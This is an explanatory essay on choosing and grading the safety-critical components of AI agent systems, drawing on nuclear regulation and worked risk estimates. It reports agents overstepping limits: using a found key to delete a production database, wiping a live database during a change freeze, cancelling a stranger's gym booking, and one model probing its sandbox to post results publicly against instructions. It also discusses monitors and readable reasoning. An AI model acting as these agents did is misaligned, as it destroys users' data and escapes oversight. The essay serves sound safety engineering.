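# Designating safety-critical components of AI systems during staged design

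## Safety functions, design stages and the missing failure data

The safety-critical components of a system are the parts that keep a fault from causing serious harm. In an AI system, most of them are outside the model, such as a layer that limits which commands it can run, a second program that checks its output, a switch that halts it, or a person who approves certain steps. Engineers who build nuclear plants, aircraft and chemical works identify such parts early, record the choice, and hold those parts to stricter rules than the rest of the design. A team building an AI system can do the same, but it has to choose the parts before they exist and before anyone has seen one fail. It can't wait, because the choice shapes the rest of the design.

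On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, in nine seconds. A coding agent is a language model equipped to run commands and edit files by itself, and the production database was the live one, with customers' records. According to the founder's account in Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*, the agent was working in a test environment when it hit a problem with its credentials, found an access key in an unrelated file and used that key to delete storage that belonged to the live system. The hosting company, Railway, required no confirmation for such a command, and the backups were stored close enough to the database to be deleted with it. Railway later restored the data. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry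 in a public incident monitor, reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. PocketOS had written explicit safety rules into the agent's configuration, but they did not prevent the deletion. The extent of the damage depended on what the key could access, the lack of a confirmation step and the location of the backups, all of which people had decided before the agent started work.

### The basic terms

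A hazard is an event or condition that leads to harm unless something intervenes. At PocketOS, the hazard was the destruction of customer records. A safety function states what must happen to prevent or limit the harm, without specifying which part of the system will do it. An example is "no command from the agent can destroy customer records beyond recovery." A component is whatever carries out the function, and may be a piece of software, a procedure or a human action. In this example, it could be a key that cannot delete anything or a backup that the agent cannot reach. A component becomes a relied-on component once the argument for the system's safety depends on it.

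Safety work can start early because a team can agree on a safety function before choosing the equipment that will perform it. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Integration of Safety into the Design Process* (2016), a standard for nuclear facilities, has designers first describe a safety function as an objective in a given accident, and only later turn it into performance criteria for particular equipment.

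A demand is an occasion on which a relied-on component has to act, such as when the agent issues a command to erase a table. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the component fails to act correctly when a demand occurs. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, defines the term more narrowly, as the chance that a device is out of service when someone needs it. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a chapter on applying the standard to software, distinguishes the two meanings. A program that is always running is never out of service, so its probability of failure on demand under the standard's definition is zero, however often it gives the wrong answer. A monitor on an AI agent can fail by being offline or by running normally but letting the harmful command through. The broader meaning is the one that matters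 for AI because it covers both kinds of failure.

### A coding agent with a production database

An invented case, used from here on, puts numbers to these terms. All of its figures are illustrative.

A company lets a coding agent write to its production database. The hazard is the destruction or leak of customer records. The agent does 200,000 tasks a year and attempts a hazardous action in one of 10,000, which gives 20 demands a year. The company tolerates 0.02 harmful outcomes a year, or one in fifty years on average. If every hazardous action that gets past the protections does harm, then

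harmful outcomes per year = demands per year × probability that the protections fail on a demand

and 0.02 = 20 × 0.001. The protections together may fail on at most one demand in 1,000. That target belongs to the whole set of protections, and dividing it among individual components is a separate calculation.

The result is only as accurate as the demand rate used to calculate it. If the agent attempted something hazardous in one in every 1,000 tasks, the company would face 200 demands a year and would need protections that fail on no more than one demand in 10,000.

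Published measurements do not settle which rate is realistic, because they come from tests built to provoke the behaviour. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four commercial and open-source agents about 7,500 times on 500 harmless requests, such as tidying a folder that held the only copy of the production credentials among junk files. The agents overstepped in 0.2% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and the model. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt reported incidents offline and found that agents based on five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions. Both studies included a trap in every test, so estimating a field rate would require multiplying their results by the share of ordinary tasks that contain such a trap, which neither study measured. If a quarter of encounters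 with a trap led to a hazardous attempt, one such attempt in 10,000 tasks would correspond to one trap in every 2,500. That frequency is plausible for some companies and badly wrong for others, and a team would need its own logs to know whether it applies.

### From concept to deployment

Large engineering projects pass through stages whose names vary little between fields. The table lists the stages for a nuclear facility alongside what a team might decide at each one for the coding agent.

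| Stage | What the U.S. Department of Energy expects of a nuclear facility | The coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Compare alternatives; name the major safety functions, such as confinement and fire protection, and the major systems that will serve them | State that no action of the agent may destroy or leak customer records; weigh direct write access against work on a copy |
| Preliminary design | Complete the hazard and accident analyses for the facility as a whole; select and classify the safety systems | Choose the main systems, for instance a permission layer and a monitor, without yet choosing products or settings |
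| Detailed design | Bring the design to 90 percent completion, with drawings, specifications and acceptance criteria for tests | Write the permission rules; select the monitor's model and its alarm threshold |
| Deployment | Build, test, review readiness, begin operation | Test the protections together; open write access |

The second row matters most for what follows. By the end of preliminary design, the Department wants the safety systems documented and reviewed by a team of experts, but it does not expect component-level design to be complete. It makes an exception for safety equipment with a long delivery time, saying it is prudent to complete its design early.

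The reason for this order is cost. The Department warns that leaving safety features out of the early design can make later changes prohibitively expensive. NASA's training module *Exploration Systems Engineering* explains more generally that early decisions commit later work and that mature systems are harder to change. Designers know less early on, so the Department requires conservative margins and assumptions at first. It also wants designers to record where they added extra caution because the design was immature, so that they can relax it when they know more.

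### How AI development departs from the stages

In a nuclear project, the component follows from the specification. An AI team often starts with its largest component already in hand, because it has bought access to a general-purpose model that someone else trained. No document lists what that model will do in each situation. Traditional design gives each component a written functional specification, but the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a learned component's specification as a set of training examples. That specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example for every possible input. The report mainly covers perception in vehicles and robots, where designers choose the training data for the task, which a company that rents a language model does not do.

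The team also learns late what the model does. National Academies authors conclude that some of the assumptions behind a learned component cannot be checked before deployment, in particular the assumption that training covered the ways in which unfamiliar inputs will differ from familiar ones. Testing reduces the uncertainty, but the results depend heavily on the prompt and the software around the model. When Qu and colleagues deleted the part of the prompt that specified what the agent was allowed to touch, Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of the paired scenarios, up from none. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product it ran in. The product that asks before continuing overstepped far less often than the three more permissive ones. The demand rate in the coding-agent example therefore depends on the combination of model, prompt and surrounding software,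 and a team can measure it only after building most of them.

Suppliers also replace models every few months, while a nuclear plant keeps its main equipment for decades. Wang and colleagues ran a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 63 of their rebuilt incidents. It caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models on the same incidents, and it caused no harm in five incidents that at least four of the earlier models had repeated. A later model could as easily do worse. Either way, the number of demands on the protections changes while the protections stay the same.

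The staged method still works despite these departures. In the example, the safety function is that customer records survive whatever the agent does, and this applies to any model the company might install. The choice to place a permission layer between the agent and the database also holds, and engineers can write the layer's rules in the ordinary way. The departures mostly affect the numbers, so a team at the preliminary stage has to treat its demand rate as a cautious bound and revisit it with each new model.

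### Why there are no failure records to consult

Plant designers can usually look up how often relays and valves like theirs have failed, but no comparable records exist for a monitor that has not yet been configured and will watch a newly released agent.

Waiting for a record to build up does not work either, because serious demands are rare. Protections that exactly met the company's target would fail once in fifty years on average. A model that stays in service for four months would place about seven demands on them. One would expect seven successes whether the protections fail once in 1,000 demands or once in fifty.

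Public incident reports are good evidence about which hazards to design against, but they cannot yield a probability of failure on demand. Wang and colleagues collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. They had to correct 76 of the records against better sources and found two more that the sources contradicted. Of the 199 incidents that met their criteria, 63 dated from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026. Seventy-two had caused harm in actual use, and 62 of those involved no attacker, only an agent that missed something ordinary while doing its task, such as a database shared with the live site. Calculating a probability of failure on demand requires the number of demands as well as the number of failures, and a deletion that a permission layer blocked seldom reaches the news.

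The way software fails is a deeper obstacle. TÜV Rheinland's *An introduction to safety-critical software* explains that hardwired safety systems fail mostly through age and wear, and software-based ones mostly through systematic errors. IEC 61508 defines a random hardware failure as one that occurs at an unpredictable time as a part degrades. It defines a systematic failure as one that follows deterministically from some cause and can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the like. All software failures are systematic. An engineer can look up the wear-out rate for a population of valves, but a program does not wear out. It either contains a fault or does not, and if it fails on a given input, it will fail on that input every time. Once programmers fix the fault, they have a new item, and the old item's record no longer strictly applies.

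Even safety engineers do not find the line between systematic and random failures entirely clear. When a colleague quoted both definitions, Morgan (2018) called them "more than a little mystifying" in *Systematic and random error in systems*. Language models complicate the distinction because their output is randomly sampled, so the same input can produce different actions. A reconstructed incident shows how far the systematic label still fits. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database containing data on more than 1,200 executives during a declared freeze on changes (Fortune, 2025). Wang and colleagues reconstructed the case as a bug-fixing task in which the project's tests used the production database, so an agent that ran the tests to check its fix wiped the records. Current models did this in about half the sessions. They wiped the records in none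 of the 15 control sessions, which were identical except that the tests used a temporary database.

Any single run of that task therefore has roughly an even chance of causing harm, but the cause is fixed, and removing it removes the harm. Wang and colleagues also reran 15 of their reconstructions 30 times each with one model. Every reconstruction that had produced harm before did so again, and the others still produced none. For a designer's purposes, this is systematic failure, because the fault will return whenever the conditions do, and neither waiting nor replacing a component with an identical one will remove it.

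Failure probabilities are meaningful for software, although engineers sometimes conclude otherwise. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* gives the standard explanation that a program's response to an input may be fixed, but the inputs arrive by chance, so the failures do too. The probability of failure on demand is then the share of demands that hit a fault, and it depends on the mix of demands as much as on the component. Suppose the company's monitor, acting as its only protection, catches every hazardous command except a deletion buried in a test script. If one demand in 1,000 takes that form, the monitor meets the target. If the next model runs test scripts more freely and the share rises to one in 100, the same monitor facing the same 20 demands a year will allow a harmful outcome every five years instead of every fifty.

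## What it means to rely on a component for safety

The company in that calculation clearly relied on the monitor, which was its only protection. Most designs have several protections, along with prompts, logs and filters that may or may not help, so the team has to decide which of these its safety argument depends on. Regulators and engineers have written definitions for this purpose, but they cover different sets of components.

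### Three definitions

The U.S. rules for plants that process nuclear fuel contain the narrowest definition. In eCFR's *§ 70.4 Definitions*, part of the online edition of federal regulations, "items relied on for safety" are the equipment, structures and staff activities that a plant relies on to prevent certain accidents or limit their consequences. These are accidents that could exceed the plant's performance requirements, which limit the risk of serious accidents. The definition refers to a "minimum set necessary for compliance" and lets operators add further items. Whether a given pump belongs to the minimum set therefore depends on the plant's safety analysis as well as on the pump. Under the procedure in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Integrated Safety Analysis*, the operator identifies possible accident sequences, designates the items that prevent or mitigate them, and describes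 the management measures, such as maintenance and training, that keep the items available and reliable.

The European Union's AI Act has a wider definition, which the Digital Omnibus package amended in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the new text, under which a component of a product or an AI system is a "safety component" if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. The Omnibus added that a component has a safety function if it is meant to prevent or reduce such risks. According to the European Parliament, obligations for AI systems embedded as safety components in regulated products apply from August 2, 2028.

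Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) calls the new wording a narrower test, and ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* reports that systems used solely for convenience, performance optimisation or general assistance no longer count as high-risk. But the added words limit only the first half of the definition. The two halves are still joined by "or", so a component that nobody intended as a protection still qualifies if its failure endangers someone. The supplier also has considerable influence over whether the first half applies, because the Act takes a system's intended purpose from the supplier's own instructions, sales materials and technical documents.

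NASA's test is the widest. *SWE-205* classifies software as safety-critical if it does any one of five things: causes or contributes to a hazardous condition, controls or mitigates one, controls a safety-critical function, limits the damage, or detects a potentially hazardous state and takes corrective action. An older NASA checklist also covered some software just because it ran on the same processor as safety-critical software.

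The differences come from three separate ideas. A part can cause harm by failing, be meant to prevent harm, or be credited in the safety argument, which means the argument relies on it for some amount of risk reduction. The parts of the coding-agent system are classified differently under each idea.

| Part | Can its failure cause harm? | Is it there to prevent harm? | Does the safety argument credit it? |
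|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Yes | No | Disputed, as explained below |
| Permission layer | Only when the agent attempts something hazardous | Yes | Yes |
| Monitor | Only when the agent attempts something hazardous | Yes | Yes |
| Emergency stop | Yes, if it halts the agent halfway through a database change | Yes | Only if the risk estimate includes it |
| Model supplier's own safety filter | Only when the agent attempts something hazardous | Yes | No, if the company leaves it out of the estimate |

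NASA's criteria cover every row in the table, which suits a search for hazards. The nuclear definition covers only the parts with a "yes" in the last column. Designation also covers only those parts, because it is meant to protect the assumptions behind the risk estimate.

### The removal test

The nuclear phrase "minimum set" suggests a way to fill in the last column, which is to remove the component from the design, redo the risk estimate, and check whether the result is still acceptable. If it is not, the argument relies on that component.

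Suppose the company plans a permission layer that it expects to fail on one demand in 100 and a monitor that it expects to fail on one in 10, and assume for now that the two fail independently. With 20 demands a year, the estimate is 20 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.02 harmful outcomes a year, which just meets the target. The estimate rises to 0.2 a year, or one every five years, without the monitor, and to two a year without the permission layer. The company relies on both components because removing either one would miss the target.

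The size of the change also shows how much credit each component receives, which is a factor of 10 for the monitor and 100 for the permission layer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission agreed in *Domestic Licensing of Special Nuclear Material* (2000), the notice that introduced the current fuel-plant rules, that operators could grade the upkeep of each item by how much it reduces risk. The Commission did not require them to quantify that reduction.

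The removal test checks whether the company's safety argument relies on a component, regardless of whether the component works. If the monitor actually catches nothing, the argument still relies on it, and the company is unknowingly running at ten times the risk it tolerates. The estimate for any component that fails the test therefore has to be right.

Suppose the company adds a second monitor as good as the first. If all three protections fail independently, the estimate drops to 0.002. Removing either monitor brings it back to 0.02, which is acceptable, so a team that tests one component at a time will conclude that neither monitor matters. But removing both raises it to 0.2, so the test has to cover combinations. The company can either designate the pair as one item or designate one monitor and leave the other out of the estimate.

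The second choice is safer. NASA tells its analysts to consider that redundant flight computers running the same software can fail in the same way, and so can two monitors built on the same language model. Using different models helps, but by an unknown amount. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call it naive to multiply the failure probabilities of two different systems, because some situations are hard for any system to interpret and nobody has a feasible way to confirm that the failures are independent.

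Suppose an engineer replaces the monitor, must approve every command that alters many records, and is likewise credited with stopping nine in ten hazardous commands. Removing the engineer raises the estimate to 0.2, so the engineer's action is a relied-on component. The nuclear definition explicitly includes such actions. When one commenter objected that written procedures change too often to list as items, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission replied that the item would typically be the person's action and that operators did not have to list the procedure.

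The safety credit claimed for a component is harder to defend than its classification. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people who supervise automation typically either ignore it or trust it completely. An engineer who approves everything has a probability of failure on demand of one, even though nothing looks broken. For new fuel plants, FindLaw's *§ 10.70.64 Requirements for new facilities or new processes at existing facilities* records a preference for engineered controls over administrative ones, which depend on people following rules.

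The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. A log that someone reads the next morning cannot prevent a deletion like that, so removing the log leaves the estimate at 0.02. NASA applies the same reasoning to safety-critical software, where the response to a detected problem has to finish before harm would occur.

The log might still matter in two ways. If the company's argument includes restoring lost records, and only the log shows which records to restore, then removing the log makes the loss permanent, so the log is a relied-on component. The log may also be the company's source for the figure of 20 demands a year. In that role it is evidence and prevents nothing, but the estimate is unreliable if the log is wrong. The fuel-plant rules similarly require operators to be able to retrieve failure records so that they can judge how reliable their items are.

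**Readable reasoning.** Many language models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act, and a monitor can read it. A team cannot remove this the way it could remove a separate part, because it is a property of the model, but the team can still ask what would happen without it. Suppose the monitor catches nine in ten hazardous commands when it can read the agent's reasoning and only half when it cannot. If the next model's reasoning is unreadable or misleading, the estimate rises to 20 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.1, five times the target.

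The safety argument therefore relies on the property. The newest U.S. reactor rules allow for this by counting the "inherent characteristics" of equipment among a plant's design features (eCFR, *§ 53.020 Definitions*). For the coding agent, the practical course is to designate the monitor as safety-critical and record that its credit depends on the model's reasoning being readable. Someone then has to check that the reasoning is still readable whenever the supplier changes the model.

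The model's supplier may run its own filter on dangerous commands. The company cannot inspect the filter, and the supplier may change it without notice, so the company gives it no credit in the risk estimate. The filter still adds defence in depth, so the real risk is probably lower than the estimate, and the safety argument still holds if the supplier removes the filter.

Nuclear power stations have a comparable arrangement. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an operational control system, a limitation system that intervenes when the plant approaches the edge of its safe range, and a shutdown system. The limitation system almost certainly reduces how often the shutdown system has to act, but the plant relies on the shutdown system to meet its safety goals.

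A company can also credit a safeguard without noticing. Suppose the agent's prompt tells it which systems it may touch, and the company measured its 20 demands a year with that prompt in place. Qu and colleagues found that deleting such limits from the prompt raised overstepping sharply. If deleting them raised this company's demand rate tenfold, the estimate would rise to 0.2, so the company relies on the prompt even though nobody listed it. The company also relies on the supplier's filter if it counted only the attempts that got past the filter. A team can leave a safeguard uncredited only if the demand rate would be the same with the safeguard switched off.

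### Relying on the model itself

The same reasoning applies to the model's training. The company's figure of one hazardous attempt in 10,000 tasks is for a model that usually behaves well. If a model with the same skills made a hazardous attempt once in 100 tasks, it would place 2,000 demands on the protections each year and cause two harmful outcomes at the same failure probability. The company therefore already relies on the model's trained behaviour, by the removal test. People disagree about whether it is entitled to do so.

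Bloomfield and Rushby, who specialise in the assurance of critical computer systems, argue that it should avoid doing so as far as possible. They call their position the dependability perspective, which has three steps.

Engineers have to base their confidence in a critical part mostly on understanding its design, because testing alone provides too little. If a system runs for some period without failing and engineers know nothing else about it, it has about even odds of running for another period of the same length without failing. The company tolerates one failure in 1,000 demands, but a test of 1,000 demands without a failure would give it only about even odds of no failures in the next 1,000. If engineers already have strong reasons to think the design has no faults, the same test supports confidence over roughly ten times as many demands.

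Learned components do not provide such reasons. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the system performs well on examples, and nobody can work through the result and show that it behaves safely in every case. This argument does not depend on Bloomfield and Rushby's further claim that language models have no model of the world, which is harder to defend now than when they made it. Even if a model is very capable, it may still be impossible to derive its behaviour from its design.

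A system's safety should depend on components simpler than the model, called guards, that check what the model does. A guard built by conventional methods can be simple enough to understand almost completely, in which case the safety argument needs few or no assumptions about the model.

In the coding-agent example, the best guard of this kind is a database key without permission to delete anything. Engineers can read the permission rule and reason about every command it covers. If the rule has no gap, it blocks 200,000 attempts as reliably as 20, so protection against that hazard no longer depends on the demand rate or on the model's good behaviour, which keeps that rate low.

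The main reply is that a simple guard can only enforce simple rules, and whether an action is harmful often depends on the task. A command that overwrites every customer's address may make a requested correction or destroy the company's records. An export of 10,000 email addresses may be the monthly invoice run or a leak. To tell harmful actions from legitimate ones in such cases, a guard has to interpret the task, and the only software that can do that is another learned model.

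Bloomfield and Rushby accept much of this. They distinguish systems whose guards need no AI, such as a drone that conventional navigation keeps inside a fixed area, from systems whose guards must use AI to interpret the situation. Their example of the difficulty is a language model asked to rewrite a text, where a guard may be unable to determine whether the user is polishing writing in a second language or plagiarising. They concede that guards and internal monitors may be inadequate for advanced general-purpose models.

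In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby object that the corporate and national safety frameworks they examined reduced risk mainly by adjusting the model, for instance by fine-tuning it. They compare this to a fox guarding the henhouse. They argue that when developers can give only weak assurance for one component, the design needs another that compensates. Some developers nonetheless use evidence of alignment, meaning that a model does not pursue harmful ends, to argue that the model is safe to release.

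The disagreement is smaller than it first appears, because a component can be given more or less credit. Bloomfield and Rushby allow that statistically valid testing may be enough where an application needs only modest confidence. The company's claim about its demand rate is similarly modest. During a model's four months of service, the company would expect about seven hazardous attempts if the rate were one in 10,000 tasks and about 67 if it were one in 1,000, so it can use its own logs to tell the two rates apart. It cannot use them to show that the model will never behave differently in some rare situation, or that the model is not concealing what it does. Credit for frequent, visible behaviour is therefore much easier to justify than credit for good intentions.

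A company can also reduce its reliance on learned components by changing the task. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an automated shuttle bus on its own track, so that it no longer has to recognise pedestrians. Similarly, the coding agent could work on a copy of the database, so that the company has to judge what the changes mean only when it moves them into the live system. If a harm remains that no simple rule describes, the company has to rely on a learned component to prevent it, either the agent or its monitor, and should record how much it relies on that component.

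### How much to designate

If so many parts can turn out to matter, a cautious team may want to designate all of them. The case against doing so has four premises:

1. Every designation creates work. For safety-critical software, NASA wants tests that exercise all of the code and a limit on how complex its branching may be, or a written risk assessment that justifies the exception.
2. A team has limited time for such work.
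3. The work reduces risk only if it reaches a component whose failure would matter.
4. Designating components that do not matter therefore takes care away from those that do.

Fuel-plant operators made a version of this argument to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before the 2000 rules. They complained that the draft rules on controlling changes would require a formal evaluation for new paint colours and planting shrubs. The Commission kept its wording. It answered that a quick screening would be enough for harmless changes, but that a seemingly minor one, such as a drinking fountain in a radiological control area, could affect safety. The reply is sound about screening, since a team can look briefly at every change, but it does not show that a team can apply full rigour to every component.

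The premise about limited time is an engineering judgement more than a measured result, and it weakens as checking becomes faster. Bloomfield and Rushby give a reason that does not depend on this premise. Complexity is a source of faults, so engineers try to keep the critical parts few, small and separate from everything else. A team that designates the whole system as critical loses that separation.

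The case against designating too little also has four premises:

1. Engineers treat an undesignated component as ordinary, so they may change it without a safety review.
2. The risk estimate assumes that the components it depends on still work as they did when the team made it.
3. A failed protection usually goes unnoticed until a demand occurs.
4. If the estimate depends on an undesignated component, the real risk can therefore rise while the stated risk stays the same.

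The best evidence comes from aviation. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to check that the software met its safety requirements. They trace the accidents to the earlier steps of identifying hazards and setting the requirements. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose MCAS flight-control software could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. The designers had not dealt with how likely that sensor was to fail or how dangerous a failure would be.

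Designating too many components is easier to notice than designating too few, because the excess shows up in the budget and schedule, whereas developers may discover a missing designation only after an accident. This is a reason to lean towards designating more components while the design is immature, provided that the designations do not all carry the same burden.

U.S. nuclear rules grade parts by their role in safety. Under the new reactor rules in eCFR, "safety-related" parts are those the operator needs in order to demonstrate compliance with the main safety criteria, and they must meet the applicable quality-assurance requirements. A middle grade covers other parts that the plant relies on for adequate defence in depth or that perform risk-significant functions. These may have to meet only selected quality-assurance requirements, and the remaining parts receive no special treatment.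 EFCOG, a group of Department of Energy contractors, describes a similar distinction that the department uses. Parts in the upper class are necessary to limit the public's exposure to radioactive material, and the lower class includes major contributors to defence in depth.

For the coding agent, the permission layer and the first monitor belong in the top grade. A second monitor belongs in the middle grade because the estimate meets the target without it but the company would need it if the first monitor proved worse than expected. The prompt that specifies which systems the agent may access also belongs in the top grade, unless the company measures the demand rate with those instructions removed and still meets the target.

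## Designating components before the detailed design exists

The company can grade its permission layer and monitor before anyone has written the layer's rules or chosen the monitor's model. It is harder to decide whether an outside reviewer should approve a design on that basis. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gave such an approval in March 2005, for a plant meant to process tonnes of plutonium.

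### The mixed-oxide plant at Savannah River

In February 2001, Duke Cogema Stone & Webster, a contractor of the U.S. Department of Energy, asked for permission to build a plant at the department's Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The plant was to turn surplus plutonium from weapons into mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides for commercial reactors.

U.S. rules require two approvals for a plant that will handle plutonium. Before construction, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must find that the design bases of the main safety systems, together with the builder's quality-assurance programme, give reasonable assurance of protection against accidents and natural events. Before the plant can hold any plutonium, its operator needs a separate licence, based on a much more detailed analysis. The NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation Report on the Construction Authorization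 Request* (2005) explains the construction decision.

The applicant named what the rules call "principal structures, systems, and components", which are relied-on components identified at an early stage of design. Under guidance the staff followed, naming one is practically the same as designating an item relied on for safety. The applicant gave each component a safety function and a design basis. The NRC defines a design basis as the functions a component must perform and the values, or ranges of values, that bound its design. Those values can come from accepted engineering practice or from calculations and experiments on a possible accident.

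One of the hazards was "red oil", an explosive product that can form when organic solvent meets nitric acid at high temperature. The applicant assigned three systems to prevent it. One controls temperature and time, another controls which chemicals enter the vessels, and a third removes gas and heat. The table gives some of the design bases for red oil and other hazards.

| System | Safety function | Design basis in 2005 |
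|---|---|---|
| Process safety control subsystem | Keep solutions that contain organic solvent below a safe temperature | Below 135 °C |
| Process safety control subsystem | Limit how long solvent stays with oxidising chemicals | The time of concern is on the order of years; a later analysis will set the limit |
| Offgas treatment system | Remove heat from the vessels | Capacity for 1.2 times the energy produced in and supplied to the system |
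| Chemical safety controls | Confirm the chemical state of the plutonium before adding oxalic acid | Only a "low" concentration of the dangerous state; a later analysis will set the figure |
| Storage canister | Stay sealed after a fall | Outer canister leak-tight after falling 9.14 metres |
| Facility worker action | Limit exposure | Workers leave the affected area |

Some entries are precise, and others are little more than promises. Several specify a result but not how to achieve it. For the vessel where an electric current dissolves plutonium, the applicant committed to keeping hydrogen below a quarter of the concentration at which it can burn. The acid must be strong enough to keep hydrogen below that limit, but the staff's summary lists the required strength as "not specified".

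The applicant also postponed the list of individual parts, the full safety analysis, and the demonstration that serious accidents affecting people outside the plant's boundary would be rare enough. The staff put off considering the risk from neighbouring government facilities because it expected to know more about them by the time of the licence application.

### Why the staff accepted a list of systems

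The fuel-plant rules of 2000 allow an operator to describe an item it relies on for safety as a whole system, if the description is detailed enough to show how the item's function relates to the plant's risk limits. For accidents inside the process, the NRC staff judged the strategy and the named systems "at a conceptual level", by whether they could guide engineers to a design that met the limits, which is a narrower question than whether the plant would be safe. The staff compared them with normal industry practice and assumed that the operator would later set test intervals short enough to make each system sufficiently dependable.

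The staff independently checked the blast pressure the applicant had calculated for nearby explosions. It also asked for dose calculations where it doubted that workers could put on a mask or leave in time after a dropped load. The review took four years and went through two drafts, each with a list of open questions. The staff closed all the questions before approval.

The two-step process also made it easier to accept an incomplete design. An error in the construction decision could waste a great deal of money, but it could not cause a plutonium release because the plant would not yet contain any plutonium. The NRC's *Mixed Oxide Fuel Fabrication Facility Construction Authorization* states that the findings needed for possession and use "are deferred". It required the company to build to the stated design bases and made two technical points explicit conditions. One limited how close nuclear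 material may come to a chain reaction. The other required the air-conditioning in the emergency control rooms to keep hazardous chemicals below a set concentration.

The NRC's *Mixed Oxide Fuel Fabrication Facility Licensing* gives the later history. The company applied for its operating licence in September 2006, with a summary of the full safety analysis. Construction began in 2007, about three years before the staff published its review of the application in December 2010. In August 2011 the NRC amended the authorisation, adding a reference to the design basis in the licence application and removing the condition on the control-room air-conditioning. In October 2018 the Department of Energy's nuclear security agency ended the contract, and work stopped. The NRC terminated the authorisation in February 2019. It never issued an operating licence, and no nuclear material ever reached the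 site.

The record therefore gives early designation only limited support. The NRC reached a reasoned decision on a list of systems, the applicant later supplied the detailed analysis, and the NRC changed the early commitments through a formal amendment. But nobody confirmed that the finished systems matched their design bases, and no system ever had to respond to a real demand.

### Safety from the concept stage

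Whereas the NRC was reviewing someone else's design, the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) tells its own project teams how to prepare one. Its standard covers new nuclear facilities and major modifications to existing ones, and it binds a contractor only if the contract includes it. An earlier edition, DOE (2008), gives the purpose as avoiding "costly late reversals of design decisions involving safety".

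That edition also calls for assessing the risks of proceeding on incomplete knowledge and the savings that may become possible when the team knows more. A 2007 DOE draft has the project start a written safety strategy before conceptual design and refine it throughout that stage, with safety specialists and designers on the same team. DOE (2025), a newer standard for facilities under the department's nuclear energy office, including fuel manufacturing and test reactors, also covers building safety into the design.

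### The argument for designating early

Both agencies act on an argument that can be set out in four steps:

1. A team can state what has to happen to prevent a harm before it knows which parts will do it.
2. The basic layout of a system limits which protections it can have.
3. Changing the layout costs more the later it happens.
4. A team should therefore designate functions, and the main systems that serve them, while the layout is still open.

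Designers can define a safety function before choosing the components that perform it. The applicant knew that the solvent had to stay below 135 °C before anyone had chosen a temperature sensor. The coding agent's safety function likewise does not depend on which model is used. Defining functions first is less reliable for harms that depend on the capabilities a particular model turns out to have.

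**Layout.** In the mixed-oxide plant, workers would have handled plutonium in sealed boxes kept at a lower air pressure than the surrounding rooms, so that a small hole would draw air in rather than let plutonium out. Keeping the pressure low takes fans, ducts and filters throughout the building, which are hard to add once the walls are up. Software is easier to rearrange, but a permission layer protects a database only if every route to it passes through that layer. At PocketOS, the agent found a key that gave it another route to the database.

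Sometimes the missing protection belongs in a system the team does not own. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, retell the case of an Australian who asked an agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking software did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested the flaw by removing the first person on the list. It could not restore the booking afterwards. The check belonged in the gym's software, where the user could not have added it, but whoever set up the agent could have limited which booking commands it could send.

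Lu and Bengio identify ten types of failure in this case and several incidents in cybersecurity tests. They place five only in the system around the model, two only in the model, and three in both. This suggests that designers can deal with many failures before they know much about the model. The evidence is weak because Lu and Bengio classified only a handful of incidents, in hindsight, while arguing for safety by design.

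The layout also includes choices made in training. If training makes a model's reasoning unreadable, adjusting the monitor that reads it can't fix the problem later.

The claim that late changes are expensive is the weakest step when this argument is applied to AI, because a team can often rewrite software in days, while a builder cannot move a concrete wall. The larger problem with a late change is the harm or lost work before it is ready. Suppose the company opens write access with only the monitor in place and takes three months to add the permission layer. If the database faces five demands in that time and the monitor misses one in ten, the company should expect 0.5 harmful outcomes, which is 25 years' worth at the 0.02 a year it tolerates. It could instead suspend the agent for those three months and give up about 50,000 tasks.

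### Abilities that appear after training

The main objection to early designation is that an AI system's hazards depend on abilities that its developers discover only after training it, and tests of the finished model can still miss some of those abilities. Engineers can study red oil in a laboratory before they design a plant, but AI developers cannot study a model before it exists.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes such a case. The company had trained a general-purpose model to work by itself for very long periods, and the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, it behaved in ways that pre-deployment evaluations had not caught, and OpenAI suspended access to it.

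In one incident, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions asked for a submission on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, the enclosure meant to keep it from reaching outside systems, and then posted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had not found such flaws and gave up on that part of the task. OpenAI soon closed the submission. The leak did little damage, but OpenAI could not undo it because other contestants had already seen the submission, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

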